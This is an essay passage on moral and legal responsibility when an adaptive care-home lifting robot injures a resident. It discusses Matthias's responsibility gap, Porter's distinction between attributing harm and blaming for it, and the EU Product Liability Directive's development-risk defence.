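The developers of the lifting robot in Porter's care home had worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make it safe. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside. For no reason anyone can discover, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching Tom's shoulders and wrists and leaving him in severe pain. The robot's model did not include the mower's noise, and a careful bounded claim might not have mentioned it.

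The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may be responsible for harm of this kind. Marino and Tamburrini set out his argument in four steps:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in normal operation.
2. None of them therefore has full control over the events that lead from building and using the robot to the damage.
3. A person can be responsible only for what they control.
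4. Nobody else can be responsible either, so there is a "responsibility gap".

Marino and Tamburrini reject the third step as a general rule. Control may be necessary for moral blame, but the law has long held people liable for damage they did not control. Parents can be liable for what their children break, pet owners for what their animals do and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Under an old legal principle, whoever takes the benefits of an activity should also take its burdens. A company that profits from lifting robots can therefore owe Tom compensation even if it did nothing wrong. Society must still decide which damages to tolerate and how to share the cost, and Marino and Tamburrini want groups beyond scientists and engineers to take part in that decision.

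This compensates Tom for his injury, but it doesn't show that anyone is morally responsible for it. Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that the supposed gap concerns only moral responsibility, so Matthias could accept everything they say about liability and keep his conclusion about blame.

Porter also tries to close the gap in moral responsibility. She borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between attributing an outcome to someone, which makes it fair to assess their conduct, and blaming them for it. In her view, harm caused by an autonomous system is attributable to the people who decided to delegate the task to it. They knew they were giving up direct control, and that decision was still theirs even if they could not predict what the robot later did. A manager who sends a deputy to a meeting is in a similar position if the deputy says something unexpected.

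The people who use the system, such as David, who manages the care home, share the decision to delegate with those who designed it, set its limits and approved it. Whether they are also to blame depends on how and why they delegated. They would be blameworthy if they were negligent, or if they considered only how likely and how severe the harm was, left out moral values, and had no purpose that justified exposing people to the risk.

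Tom's robot helps residents stand and spares staff exhausting work. If these benefits justify the risk and nobody was careless, his injury is attributable to David and the developers, but they are not to blame for it. They would still owe him an explanation and help. If the home had bought the robots only to cut wages, and residents gained nothing from them, someone could be to blame for the same injury.

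David can be answerable for an injury involving the lawnmower even if he did everything right, but that does not mean he deserves punishment. Separating attribution from blame in this way makes the requirement much less demanding than it may seem. The harm was also unforeseen only in its details. Developers of adaptive robots know that their machines will meet combinations nobody has tested, and they can prepare for all of these at once by limiting the force that the motors can apply, whatever the software commands. If the developers had left out such a limit, Matthias's first step would not excuse them, even if they could not have predicted the lawnmower.

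The maker's claims affect how David and the developers share responsibility. If the maker had told David that it had never tested the robot in noisy surroundings, he could have asked the gardener to wait, and he would be partly responsible for not doing so. If the maker knew about the problem and didn't tell David, then David reasonably believed that the robot would treat Tom as a careful nurse would. He would then have satisfied Hutler and colleagues' Partnership Principle, and the blame would fall on the maker.

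### The development-risk defence

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

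The development-risk defence lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. "Objective" refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance of published research. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through software updates, so a manufacturer that updates a robot for five years has to keep up with research throughout that time.

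Porter set her story in England, outside the EU, but the same accident could happen in Lyon. It would not be enough for the maker to say that nobody had foreseen the effect of a lawnmower on the robot, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Engineers have long been able to play a loud noise beside a robot and measure how hard it pulls. Testing for jaywalkers and wet floors didn't require new science either.

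The maker has a better argument if the injury required a rare combination of noise, gesture and learned settings. Engineers could have tested any one combination but not all of them, so a court would have to decide whether a defect is discoverable when they could have found it only by luck. The directive's wording does not settle this. Ruling that such a defect is not discoverable would protect makers of learning robots in just the cases that Matthias worried about, while the opposite ruling would make the defence of little use to them.

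Member states can also restrict the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive, and the new directive allows states to keep such rules or, within limits, to introduce them for particular kinds of product. States must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A lifting robot that a home bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules, which also include the defence but base it on the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation.

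The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A resident may have no claim if the robot leaves them half-dressed in front of visitors, and the owner of a LADYBIRD certainly has no claim for ladybirds it sucks up.
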